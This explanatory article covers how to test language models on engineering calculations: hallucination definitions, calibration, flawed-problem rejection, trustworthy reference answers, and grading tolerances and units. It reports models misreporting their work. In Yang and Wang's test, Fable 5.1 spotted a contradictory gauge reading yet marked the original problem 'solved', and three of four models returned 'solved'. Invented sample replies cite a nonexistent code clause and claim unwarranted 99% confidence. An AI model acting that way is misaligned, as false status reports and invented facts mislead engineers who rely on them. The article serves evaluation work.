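# Measuring factuality, calibration and hallucination in language models used for engineering calculations and data-sensitive decisions

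## What has to be measured, and why one score is not enough

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text a user gives it. Engineers and analysts ask these models for deflections, material constants, code requirements and cost estimates, and some of the answers go straight into a design or a decision. Testing a model for this work means checking separately whether its numbers are right, whether its factual statements are true, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it declines to answer problems that have no answer.

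A small problem from structural engineering helps to keep these apart. A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end and can rotate freely there. Under a uniform load it sags most at mid-span, by

$$\delta = \frac{5wL^4}{384EI}$$

where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the material and I the second moment of area, which measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Take w = 10 kN/m, L = 6 m, E = 210 GPa (steel) and I = 8,000 cm⁴. In newtons and millimetres the top line comes to 6.48 × 10¹⁶ and the bottom line to 6.45 × 10¹⁵, so the beam sags 10.0 mm. That is the reference answer, the one a tester takes as correct and grades the model's answer against.

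### How a language model produces a number

Software first splits text into tokens, short strings of characters that the model takes in and puts out one at a time. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces numbers the same way. The beam calculation, for example, needs 6⁴, which is 1296. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software for OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1296 becomes "129" followed by "6", while Google's Gemma 3 takes one digit at a time.

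Column addition runs from right to left because each carry changes the next column to the left. A model that writes only the answer produces the leftmost digit first, so it must get the carries right before writing the columns they come from. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of artificial neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They could change the answer at one digit position by interfering with the group for that position.

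Bie and colleagues at Google asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and to write just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, for every model without a code tool. Most errors of the three strongest models came from misaligning the two numbers or carrying incorrectly in a column that sums to 9 or 10. The carrying errors were largely independent of one another. If the chance of an error at each such column is p, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% error rate over 15 columns leaves an 86% chance of a right answer. Errors accumulate in the same way in any long calculation whose steps fail independently, although few engineers add 50-digit numbers and newer models have replaced most of those tested.

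A calculator applies a fixed procedure and returns the same result every time. A model with a code tool can draw on that reliability by writing a short program for a separate computer to run. The output comes back as text, which the model copies into its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer addition errors with code execution switched on, and the remaining errors came from replies in which it skipped the tool or miscopied the result. A structural solver, such as a finite-element program, can be used in the same way.

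A tool cannot correct the choice of what to compute. If the model uses the formula for a beam with clamped ends, wL⁴/(384EI), when the beam is simply supported, the calculator will evaluate it correctly and return a fifth of the true deflection. Scores with and without tools therefore describe two different systems, and a test record has to state which one the tester ran.

Recent models need less help with standard problems. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems, with tools turned off wherever the software allowed it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each solved all 52 standard problems. Any of the four would very probably return 10.0 mm for the beam, so the beam problem is a poor test of a current model. It is still a good illustration because a reader can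 check every step.

### The terms, and how they come apart

A calculation error is a wrong number produced by a slip in arithmetic, units, rounding or method, such as entering I as 8,000 mm⁴. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a formula, constant or code clause that does not exist. The distinction is not always sharp, because a wrong number is also a false statement, and one usually has to check the working to tell which occurred.

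Even within a calculation, a wrong formula can give the right number when two errors cancel, and a sound derivation can end in a slip. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) scores the result and the reasoning separately on heat-shield calculations for hypersonic vehicles.

A model's statement is factual if it is true in the world, and grounded if it agrees with the documents or data that the user supplied. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers Paris, its answer is true but ungrounded. The same failure occurs in engineering when a test certificate gives Young's modulus as 200 GPa and the model uses the textbook value of 210 GPa. A reply can also be grounded but false, for example if it faithfully copies a misprinted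 table.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying that the value is not known. A model with wide knowledge may still be bad at this. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), but Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the least likely to give a wrong answer when it should have abstained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because common grading schemes give no credit for "I don't know".

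Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A model that is right on 60% of problems and reports 60% confidence is well calibrated but not much use for calculations. Another model might be right on 95% of problems and report 99.9% confidence every time. It is good at calculations, but its confidence figures are useless for deciding which answers to check.

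### One beam, five replies

The following replies to the beam problem are invented, but each stands for a kind of failure that testers look for.

| Reply | What is wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 mm | Nothing | Numerical grading passes it, correctly |
| 14.9 mm, from the right formula with 6⁴ written as 1926 | Arithmetic slip | Numerical grading; a check of the steps finds the place |
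| 10.0 mm, "within the 15 mm limit of clause 7.9.4", a clause that does not exist | Hallucination | A check of each factual claim against the code itself |
| 2.0 mm, "99% confident" | Clamped-end formula, and confidence that the answer does not deserve | Numerical grading for the number; a calibration test over many answers for the confidence |
| 10.0 mm, for a version whose data contradict each other | No valid answer exists | A flawed twin |

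Three of the five replies contain the figure 10.0 mm. A grader that compares only the final number with the reference answer would pass all three, but an engineer could safely use only one of them.

The 14.9 mm reply is easy to judge because it fails under any sensible tolerance (the largest difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct). The confident 2.0 mm reply is harder to judge because one wrong answer given with 99% confidence proves little about calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets about one in a hundred of those answers wrong. The tester has to collect many answers given with 99% confidence and count the wrong ones. If 20 out of 100 are wrong, users should stop relying on the 99% figure.

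The contradictory version starts from a sound statement that gives the load as 10 kN/m over the whole 6 m span and also as 60 kN in total, which agree. The tester then changes the total to 90 kN. The load is now either 10 or 15 kN/m and the deflection either 10.0 or 15.1 mm, and the reader can't tell from the statement which is right. The altered copy is a flawed twin, a solvable problem with one value or assumption changed so that no valid answer exists. A good reply points out the conflict and does not report the problem as solved. The tester also has to pose the sound version and count a rejection of it as a false alarm, because a model that rejected everything would score perfectly on the flawed version.

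Yang and Wang did this with a harder problem, in which a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed problem statement gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. GPT-6 Astra identified the contradiction and returned the status "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also identified it, but ignored the gauge reading, solved the corrected problem and marked the original "solved". The older Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 based its answer on it. Software that reads only the status field would receive "solved" from three of the four models.

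A model that solves more problems is not necessarily better at rejecting flawed ones. On Yang and Wang's harder set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed twins, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 problems and rejected 7 twins. Across all 14 models, the solving and rejection rankings agree fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.70), so a solving score gives some information about rejection. But choosing between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by solving score would have been a mistake for anyone whose input data may be faulty.

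### What a "hallucination rate" counts

Researchers and companies use "hallucination" to mean different things. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim, Gal and colleagues would keep the word for confident wrong answers and count hedged answers, such as "I am not sure, but maybe", separately, because a hedge warns the reader.

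Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it still names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. That distinction helps developers, who would fix the two faults differently. But an engineer who receives a limit from a superseded code has a wrong limit whichever fault caused it, so a test for engineering use should count it as an error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that nobody should claim a hallucination without first specifying what the output has to agree with, which seems right.

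Published hallucination scores for the same model can differ widely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the same model at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The 51% is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, not among all the questions it was asked.

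The formula can give a lower rate to a model that gives more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other 5 wrongly. Its rate is 5 out of 5, or 100%. A second model answers 40 correctly and 6 wrongly and abstains on 54, so its rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%.

It is much less clear what OpenAI's 4.2% measures. The announcement also describes a test of the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, and OpenAI did not state whether the figure comes from that test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the number changed to 2% and back within about a day of publication. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the accompanying technical document gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of items. That document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), uses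 yet another definition of "hallucination rate", the share of replies with any factual error in conversations that users had flagged as containing one. OpenAI warns that such rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. None of these figures measures how often Astra would invent a clause in a beam calculation.

### Decisions that turn on one number

A data-sensitive decision is one whose outcome changes if a single input or result is wrong. Suppose a glass partition stands under the beam and tolerates 12 mm of movement. With a calculated sag of 10.0 mm, the design passes. If the load is really 12 kN/m, the beam sags 12.1 mm and the design fails. It also fails if the span is really 6.3 m, only 5% longer, because the formula raises the span to the fourth power and the sag becomes 12.2 mm. If the partition tolerated 30 mm, neither error would change the outcome, nor would the slip that gave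 14.9 mm, even though the model's error rate would be the same.

Errors can also cause harm through later decisions that rely on them. An engineer who believes the 2.0 mm reply might save steel by choosing a beam with half the second moment of area, expecting a sag of 4 mm and getting 20 mm. Similarly, a lender that requires income of at least 1.25 times the repayments might approve a loan because a model computed a ratio of 1.26 from a table with one misread row.

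Zheng and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a single wrong value for the heat flux at the nose of a hypersonic vehicle can pass unnoticed through later calculations and violate the design margin. They conclude that a plausible but physically unjustified answer is more dangerous than a refusal. That seems right for data-sensitive decisions, but for a rough estimate with a wide margin, a model that often refuses may well be less useful than one that is sometimes slightly wrong.

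### The order of the testing work

Testing starts with the problems and their reference answers, because a wrong reference answer turns good replies into failures and corrupts every score based on it. The tester then sets the grading rules, which cover tolerance, units, and how much of the working to check. Once the tester trusts the grading, it makes sense to trace wrong numbers back to their causes. Tests of factual recall and abstention follow. Tests of stated confidence and of the error ranges a model gives for its estimates come after those, since both need graded answers for comparison. The tester then tries flawed versions of the problems, because a model's failure to reject one is most informative when it has already solved the sound version. Tests with supplied documents and faulty tables then check grounding. Only after all this can the tester judge the scores in light of a particular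 decision and the consequences of one wrong number.

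## Building test problems with reference answers that can be trusted

Even a small share of wrong reference answers distorts the score of a good model. Suppose a model solves 98% of problems correctly, 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and the model never happens to match a wrong one. Its score is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Out of 1,000 problems, the grader records 69 failures, and the model was right in 49 of them. Those 49 would mislead an engineer who reads the failures to learn where the model is weak.

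Wrong reference answers also distort calibration results. If the model is correct 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but it looks overconfident because the test measures its accuracy as 93%. Adding more problems from the same source won't help, because the same share of their reference answers will be wrong.

Wrong reference answers can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 5 of every 100 reference answers are wrong because they rely on a common textbook shortcut, and the weaker model usually takes the same shortcut. It matches 4 of the 5 wrong answers, solves the fifth problem correctly, and gets 2 of the other 95 problems wrong. Its true accuracy is 94%, but it scores 97%, four points above the better model.

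An error rate of 5% is not far-fetched. Yang and Wang cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent set of expert-level academic questions, that revised almost half of the items, and a review that found wrong author answers in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. (A revision need not mean that the answer was wrong.)

### Where reference answers come from

Textbooks are the easiest source of problems because someone has already written and checked the solutions, but many errors can arise in turning them into test files. Zheng and colleagues took their heat-shield problems from a standard graduate textbook on hypersonic flow. Scanning errors changed numbers, some problems depended on a figure or left out a given value, and misread equation references left others without a definite answer. They accepted a problem only if a reader could solve it from the statement alone,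 an expert had confirmed a single numerical answer, and the grader could reliably tell right replies from wrong ones.

Few candidates met that standard. Zheng and colleagues found 4,560 candidates by searching for words such as "calculate" and using a language model to look for problems without such words. They estimate that about a quarter were genuine. After filtering, repairs and review by three people, 420 remained. They also kept an 810-problem set from before the final cut and ran the same experiments on both sets. Scores differed enough between the two to change the order of some models. This is good evidence that cleaning matters, although the cut may also have changed the mix of topics and difficulty. Corrupting some of the answers in the 420-problem set and testing again would isolate the effect of errors.

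Experts can write new problems and solve them by hand, which avoids the scanning errors, but this is slow and experts also make mistakes. The author of a problem has trouble noticing an assumption that the wording leaves out, so it helps to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the first answer.

Property libraries supply densities, heat capacities and other material data. Two libraries can give different values and both be correct. For example, the enthalpy of liquid refrigerant R-134a at 0 °C is 200 kJ/kg under one common convention and about 52 kJ/kg under another, because the two set zero at different points. A library may also return a value for conditions where that value has no physical meaning. During the review of problems for *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), an expert rejected a problem about compressing organic compounds at temperatures above those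 at which they decompose, even though the formulas still gave an answer.

A solver gives a precise answer for the structural model the tester set up, but another engineer might reasonably idealise a joint or support differently and get a different number. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build and run structural models, compares each agent's model with a stored reference model and stored solver results. According to its documentation, a reference may not cover every solution an engineer would consider equivalent, so strict matching can mark good work as wrong.

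### Two methods, an outside solver and a set of gates

Yang and Wang generated their own problems, so they had no published answers to rely on. Their harder set has five families: a two-span steel beam with a settled support, the beam on a push-only bed described earlier, a curved strip that snaps from one shape to another, a turbine disk that spins fast enough to deform permanently, and a disk shrunk onto a shaft. For each family, a program draws dimensions and loads at random, and two independent methods compute every graded answer. For the turbine disk, one method uses a closed formula and searches for the radius at which the metal stops yielding, while the other integrates the equations numerically through the yielded zone. The program keeps a problem only if the two methods agree to one part in a million on every number.

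For a beam that sags 10 mm, the limit is a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre, which is too small to matter on a building site. It is meant to expose programming errors. Two programs with different bugs might agree to within 1% by luck, but they will hardly ever agree to six digits.

Agreement of this kind cannot reveal an error that both methods share, such as one in the governing equations they both start from. For example, the formula for the simply supported beam leaves out the small extra sag caused by shear. Hand integration and a numerical solution of the same equation would both give 10.0 mm, although a typical rolled I-section of this size sags roughly 0.3 mm more.

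Yang and Wang therefore checked three of the five families with OpenSees, a structural simulation program that other researchers developed for earthquake engineering. All 62 checks passed. They required agreement within 0.1–0.2% for the two beam families and within 3% for the snapping strip, where OpenSees describes bending more exactly than the theory behind the reference answers. OpenSees also confirmed every planted flaw in these families. For instance, when a flawed problem statement gave a load above the collapse load, the simulated beam had to collapse before reaching the stated load. The turbine disk and the shrink-fitted disk had no outside check, so a shared mistake is most likely to remain there.

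Correct arithmetic does not make a test problem reliable if the wording is ambiguous or a wrong method happens to give the right number. Four of Yang and Wang's acceptance rules, which they call gates, address these weaknesses. The last column applies each gate to the 10.0 mm beam as an example.

| Gate | Rule | Applied to the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | A yes-or-no result must lie at least 5% from the point where it would change | With a 12 mm limit, a sag of 10.0 mm passes the gate, but 11.8 mm would be too close |
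| Shortcuts | Each known shortcut must miss at least one answer by more than 10% | The clamped-end formula gives 2.0 mm, so the problem passes |
| Other readings | Every alternative reading must give the same answer to within a third of the tolerance | "A 6 m beam" might mean its overall length; with supports 5.8 m apart it sags 8.8 mm, so the tester must reword |
| Sensitivity | No answer may change by more than about 50 times the percentage change in an input | A span 1% longer adds about 4% to the sag, so the problem passes |

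The snapping strip shows why the shortcut gate is useful. A popular simplification predicts the force at which the strip snaps to within 0.3%, but its value for the bending moment at the clamp is off by 68%. If the problem required only the force, the wrong method would be marked correct, so Yang and Wang ask for both. Another gate requires the written solution to reproduce the computed answer, and a further one keeps the different types of outcome balanced.

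The choice of problems can also bias a comparison. For their standard set, Yang and Wang picked the hardest tenth of a pool of 1,280 items, using a difficulty score that did not depend on any model's answers. For the harder set, they kept problem families on which Claude Sonnet 5 often failed and dropped one that it solved. Sonnet 5 will therefore probably look worse relative to other models on that set than it would on independently chosen problems. A company deciding between models should not let any of the candidates influence which problems go into the test.

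### Templates that generate fresh problems

A template is a short program that samples the input values, calculates the answer and writes out the question. A template for the beam would sample a load and a span, pick a steel section from a catalogue, and evaluate the deflection formula. One template can produce thousands of problems, each with its own reference answer and intermediate results.

Gull and colleagues, who first called their project EngChain, had experts write 150 templates in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering. In 92 of them, a change in the inputs can change the reasoning as well as the numbers. One template asks for the average time until a pumping system fails. If it draws three pumps in series, with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 failures per 1,000 hours, any failure stops the system, so the rates add up to 1 failure per 1,000 hours and the answer is 1,000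 hours. If it draws two pumps in parallel, each lasting 2,000 hours on average, the first failure comes after an average of 1,000 hours and the surviving pump lasts another 2,000, so the answer is 3,000 hours. A model that has memorised only one of these calculations will fail on the other.

One wrong line in a template produces a wrong reference answer every time that line runs, so Gull and colleagues checked the templates in three stages. First, software ran each template 500 times and recomputed every printed calculation. Three language models then reviewed the code and sample problems. Finally, three experts in each branch solved one problem from every template by hand before seeing its answer.

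To test the experts, Gull and colleagues planted four faulty templates per branch among the real ones, with errors such as a wrong constant or a reversed sign. Every expert rejected all four. Of the 150 real templates, 22 were rejected by at least one expert in the first round, and it took six rounds of revision before all three experts approved every template. The result on the planted errors suggests that the experts can catch wrong numbers. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a question that leaves out something the answer depends on, because none of the planted errors was of that kind.

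Asking the same problem with different numbers also shows how consistent a model is, which a single version of each problem cannot show. Gull and colleagues tested eleven models from 2025 and 2026 on 15 versions of each template, 2,250 questions in all. Average scores, with half credit for partly correct answers, ranged from 81% for OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b to 99% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The share of templates on which a model got all 15 versions right ranged from 31% to 90%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 97% on average but got every version right on only 72% of templates. No model failed every version of more than five templates, so the models could solve nearly every type of problem, but not consistently.

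### Separating memory from skill

Contamination occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out, and its score overstates how well it will do on a new design. Textbook problems are especially at risk because students and teachers post solutions online. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) cites a study in which accuracy dropped by up to 8% on new questions written in the style of a popular school arithmetic test.

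The simplest protection is a hold-out set of problems that the tester never publishes. Gull and colleagues drew their 2,250 questions from a secret random seed, the number that determines everything a generator draws. They published a hash of the seed and of each question, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the content. Once they release the seed, anyone can regenerate the questions and confirm that nobody swapped them after seeing the results. Yang and Wang keep a hold-out set drawn from new seeds and plan to put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file they release. Developers can use the string to filter the files out of training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on them.

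Sending a hold-out set to a commercial model reveals the questions to the provider, which may store them or train on them. Testers can check the provider's terms on both, or draw new problems for each round.

Rewriting known problems tests memory more directly. EngiBench contains 1,760 problems, most of them from public benchmarks and university courses. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to prepare three altered versions of each one-step and multi-step problem, which people then checked. The table shows average accuracy over 16 models, with the beam example again added as an illustration.

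| Version | What the beam problem would become | One-step problems | Multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Find the sag from the load, span, stiffness and section | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Perturbed | The same task in new words, with 12 kN/m over 5 m | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge-enhanced | The task with the deflection formula supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematical | Evaluate 5 × 10 × 6000⁴ / (384 × 210,000 × 8 × 10⁷) | 89.4% | 79.2% |

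Zhou and colleagues interpret the five-point drop on perturbed multi-step problems as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. But the new problems may also be harder, because the rewriting model was told to make the answer as difficult as possible. The drop could also come from errors in the new answers, which the rewriting model had to supply wherever it changed the numbers.

Errors in the new answers can't explain much of the drop. They would have to affect about 7.5% of the problems to lower the average from 66.6% to 61.6%, and they would lower strong models' scores at least as much as weak models' scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved more than 80% of the multi-step problems, lost only 1.2 points, while the small Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4. The remaining explanations are memorization of the original problems and extra difficulty in the new ones. The experiment can't separate them,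 since both would lower a small model's score. A cleaner experiment would change only the numbers, keep the difficulty fixed and compute the new answers with a solver.

The high scores on the mathematical version also need careful interpretation. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the mathematical version of a problem about a floating platform is a single expression to evaluate. The formula is already chosen and the constants are filled in, which is most of the engineering. The higher scores on this version therefore show that many failures came from understanding the problem or setting it up, before the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues published their conference version in July 2026, but none of the 16 models is newer than 2025, so the percentages describe an older generation.

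Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Gull and colleagues reworded 275 of their problems while keeping every number, unit and symbol, and no model's score changed significantly. For nine of the eleven models, they could rule out a change of more than five points. This is evidence only against memorised wording, because a model that had memorised a problem's structure could still solve the reworded version. Memorised structure may not matter much for routine calculations, since an engineer is happy for a model to reproduce the standard solution for a simply supported beam. It matters more if the test is meant to predict performance on unfamiliar designs.

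### Whether agreement among models can replace checking

Expert review is expensive, and some datasets are too large for it. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, present 57,750 pairs of instructions and responses covering nine fields of engineering, with 50 pairs for each combination of 55 subjects, seven types of task and three levels of difficulty. They recognise that using language models to validate a test of language models is circular. To address this, they use models from different providers, average the scores of several model judges and analyse where the leading models agree. They conclude from this that the "hallucination risk" is at most 1.7%.

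Agreement among models is strong evidence for an answer only if their errors are independent. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on about one question in 8,000. Suppose instead that 3% of the questions contain a difficulty that leads all three to the same wrong answer. They will then agree on a wrong answer at least 240 times as often. A high rate of agreement would look equally reassuring in both cases.

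Different models are quite likely to make the same mistakes on engineering problems, because they learn from many of the same books and websites. Yang and Wang found that most wrong answers from their mid-ranking models matched recognisable textbook shortcuts. Using models from several companies protects against errors peculiar to one company's model, but not against mistakes that are common in the training material.

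Gull and colleagues had three models from different developers review the 150 EngTrace templates, and the models passed 147 after one round of revision. A majority of the human experts then rejected 15 of those 147, or 10.2%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% bound that Naser and colleagues claim for ERI, because the experts could also reject a template for unclear wording or an implausible scenario, and many ERI tasks are not calculations. Still, it shows that models from separate developers can approve the same faulty material at a rate well above that bound.

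The models were more useful for finding faults than for confirming that there were none. Of 45 specific faults they flagged in the EngTrace templates, 34 were real. A tester can similarly recheck any reference answer when several strong models agree on a different one. The tester should also recheck a random sample of the other answers. If the tester rechecks only the apparent failures, corrections can only raise the models' scores, and any wrong reference answer that the models share will stay in the test.

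The 1.7% figure for ERI may be right, and checking it would not take a huge effort. If experts verified about 175 randomly chosen records and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1.7%. If they found one, they would need about 280 records to support the same claim. These results would apply to the dataset as a whole, so a user who cares mainly about professional-level structural calculations would need a separate sample of those.

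## Grading a numerical answer: tolerance, units and intermediate steps

Even with reliable reference answers, the tester has to decide what counts as a match. A model's reply is often a page or more of working, and the result may appear anywhere in it, in different units from the reference answer and after several rounds of rounding. The grading rules for handling these differences can change a score by more than the gap between a good model and a poor one.

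*ThermoQA* (Düzkar, March 2026), a test of engineering thermodynamics, is a useful case because it spells out every rule. Six models each answered 293 problems three times, without tools. The problems fall into three tiers. In 110 of them, the model has to recall properties of a fluid, such as the enthalpy of water at 5 MPa and 400 °C. (Enthalpy is an energy per kilogram from which engineers calculate heat and work in flowing fluids.) Another 101 concern a single component, such as a turbine or compressor, with 5 to 12 graded values each. The other 82 cover complete power or refrigeration cycles, with 15 to 60 graded values each. Düzkar took the reference answers for water and the refrigerant R-134a from the property library CoolProp, but used NASA's formulas for air because CoolProp's enthalpies for air differ from textbook values by about 126 kJ/kg.

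### Getting the number out of the reply

Multiple-choice questions would avoid the extraction problem, but they make models look much better than they are. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 670 atmospheric science problems with and without answer options. After a correction for lucky guesses, scores were 20 to 39 points higher with options. The gap was still 12 to 27 points when problems with faulty answer keys were excluded. In some replies, the model computed a badly wrong value and then picked the nearest option.

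For open answers, testers usually ask for a fixed format and search the reply for it. In *MedPhysBench*, a test of radiation calculations for hospitals, Nusrat (2026) asks for the answer in a box. The grader reads the last box. If there is no box, it looks for a line beginning with "answer", then the last equation, then the last number. Reading from the end makes sense because models tend to state results after the working. A range or a list of alternatives fails, since otherwise a model could improve its chances by giving two numbers.

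Small oversights in extracting the answer can ruin a test. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave five open-weight models simple word problems and asked them to end with a number and a unit. The grading software accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, and the prompt did not mention this. On 1,000 problems that contained scientific notation, Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5%, the lowest of the five. Converting the notation in the same replies raised its score to 99.6%, the highest. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that extracting answers by matching text patterns substantially lowered measured performance and shifted rankings among 36 models. Some of those models had followed the format but wrote too much around the answer.

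The best protection against a faulty test is to read a sample of the failures before trusting the score. In a pilot, Nusrat traced every failure of the three strongest models by hand and found four defects in the test, three of them in how the grader read answers.

Düzkar extracts every value twice, once with text patterns and once with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and keeps whichever result is correct. Adding GPT-4.1 mini raised scores by 1–3%. The aim of testing thermodynamics rather than formatting is reasonable, but the rule uses the reference answer to choose between the two extracted values, so extraction errors can only help the model being tested. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which a language model rechecks every answer that a fixed rule rejects, and only answers rejected by both count as wrong.

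This leniency helps weak models most. Suppose two passes each wrongly credit 2% of wrong values, with no overlap, for a total of 4%. A model that is wrong half the time gains two percentage points, while one that is wrong 2% of the time gains less than a tenth of a point. A fairer rule would choose between the readings without using the reference answer and leave disagreements to a person.

Ran and colleagues avoid having to extract the answer from text in their own benchmark by having the model write a short program that outputs it, but the test then also measures programming ability. Two models specialised in climate science scored about 3% or less when answering with programs and did better when answering in prose.

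### Converting units

A grader that compares bare numbers will reject 600 nm when the reference answer is 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. Nusrat converts units with pint, a software library. In trials, the grader accepted all 7,334 reference answers rewritten in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 in an incompatible one. Units with the same dimensions can still measure different quantities. The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed energy and the sievert weights it by biological harm, so Nusrat treats them as different quantities. The same problem arises in structural engineering with newton-metres, which can express a bending moment or an energy.

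Models also make real unit errors. One of Atta-Duncan's problems asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 cm long. Mistral Small 4 answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. On problems with converted units, 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. A format check would pass all of them.

ThermoQA infers some units from the size of the number. It treats an enthalpy above 10,000 as J/kg and divides it by 1,000, and it treats an efficiency above 1 as a percentage. A correct answer of 2,585,770 J/kg is therefore accepted, but the rule as described would also accept 2,585,770 kJ/kg, which is a thousand times too large. A safer grader would convert from the unit the model wrote and count an answer without a unit as incomplete.

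Unit errors should also be counted separately. *WirelessBench* (2026) contrasts a 0.5% deviation in data throughput, which has no practical effect, with confusing dBm and dBW, two units of radio power, which makes the power wrong by a factor of 1,000 and could cut off coverage. A plain percentage of correct answers would count both errors as the same failure.

### Relative and absolute tolerance

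Most graders compare numbers by relative error,

$$e = \frac{|x - r|}{|r|}$$

where x is the model's answer and r the reference answer. For the beam that sags 10.0 mm, an answer of 10.2 mm has a relative error of 2%. The formula works well for lengths, forces and masses, where zero means that there is none of the quantity. It works badly in the cases below.

| Quantity | Reference answer | What ±2% allows | A better rule |
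|---|---|---|---|
| Sag of the beam at a support | 0 mm | Only exactly 0, and the formula divides by zero | A fixed limit, such as ±0.05 mm |
| Room temperature | 20 °C, or 293.15 K | ±0.4 degrees in Celsius, ±5.9 degrees in kelvin | A fixed limit in degrees |
| Efficiency of a large generator | 0.985 | 0.965 to 1.005, so the loss may be more than twice the true 1.5%, or negative | Grade the loss |
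| Enthalpy of liquid R-134a at 0 °C | 200 or about 52 kJ/kg, depending on the convention | ±4 or ±1 kJ/kg | Grade enthalpy differences |
| Transmitter power | 30 dBm, which is 1 watt | ±0.6 dB, or roughly ±14% in watts | Convert to watts first |

An absolute tolerance is a fixed limit in the units of the quantity. Many graders combine the two and accept an answer if

$$|x - r| \le \max(0.02\,|r|,\ a)$$

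where a is the absolute limit. Düzkar set a at 0.5 for most quantities, whatever the unit. The absolute limit then takes over for every reference answer smaller than 25, because 2% of 25 is 0.5. For an enthalpy of 3,000 kJ/kg it makes no difference. For an efficiency of 0.40, it accepts everything from −0.10 to 0.90.

Düzkar noticed that answers for quantities between 0 and 1 were passing with errors above 20%, and tightened the limit to ±0.02 for efficiencies and other dimensionless ratios. That limit still allows a 5% error on an efficiency of 0.40, which may be fine for coursework but is large for a power station.

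The correction doesn't seem to go far enough. As Düzkar states the rule, ±0.5 still applies to specific volume, the volume of one kilogram. The reference answer in one sample problem is 0.005994 m³/kg, so a reply of 0.4 would pass even though it is about 67 times the correct value. The reference value for entropy in the same problem is 5.15 kJ/(kg·K), so the limit allows an error of almost 10%. A separate absolute limit for each quantity, used only near zero, would avoid this.

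### Rounding, and how wide the tolerance should be

A tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding. Düzkar uses 2%, a figure taken from common practice in marking engineering homework. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) is much stricter. It rounds answers to the number of digits that an online calculator displays and marks them right or wrong. One of its examples of an error is an answer of 0.003839 N where the correct value is 0.003827 N, a difference of 0.3%. Matching rounded values also creates arbitrary boundaries. With one decimal place, 10.049 and 10.051 round to 10.0 and 10.1, so they count as different.

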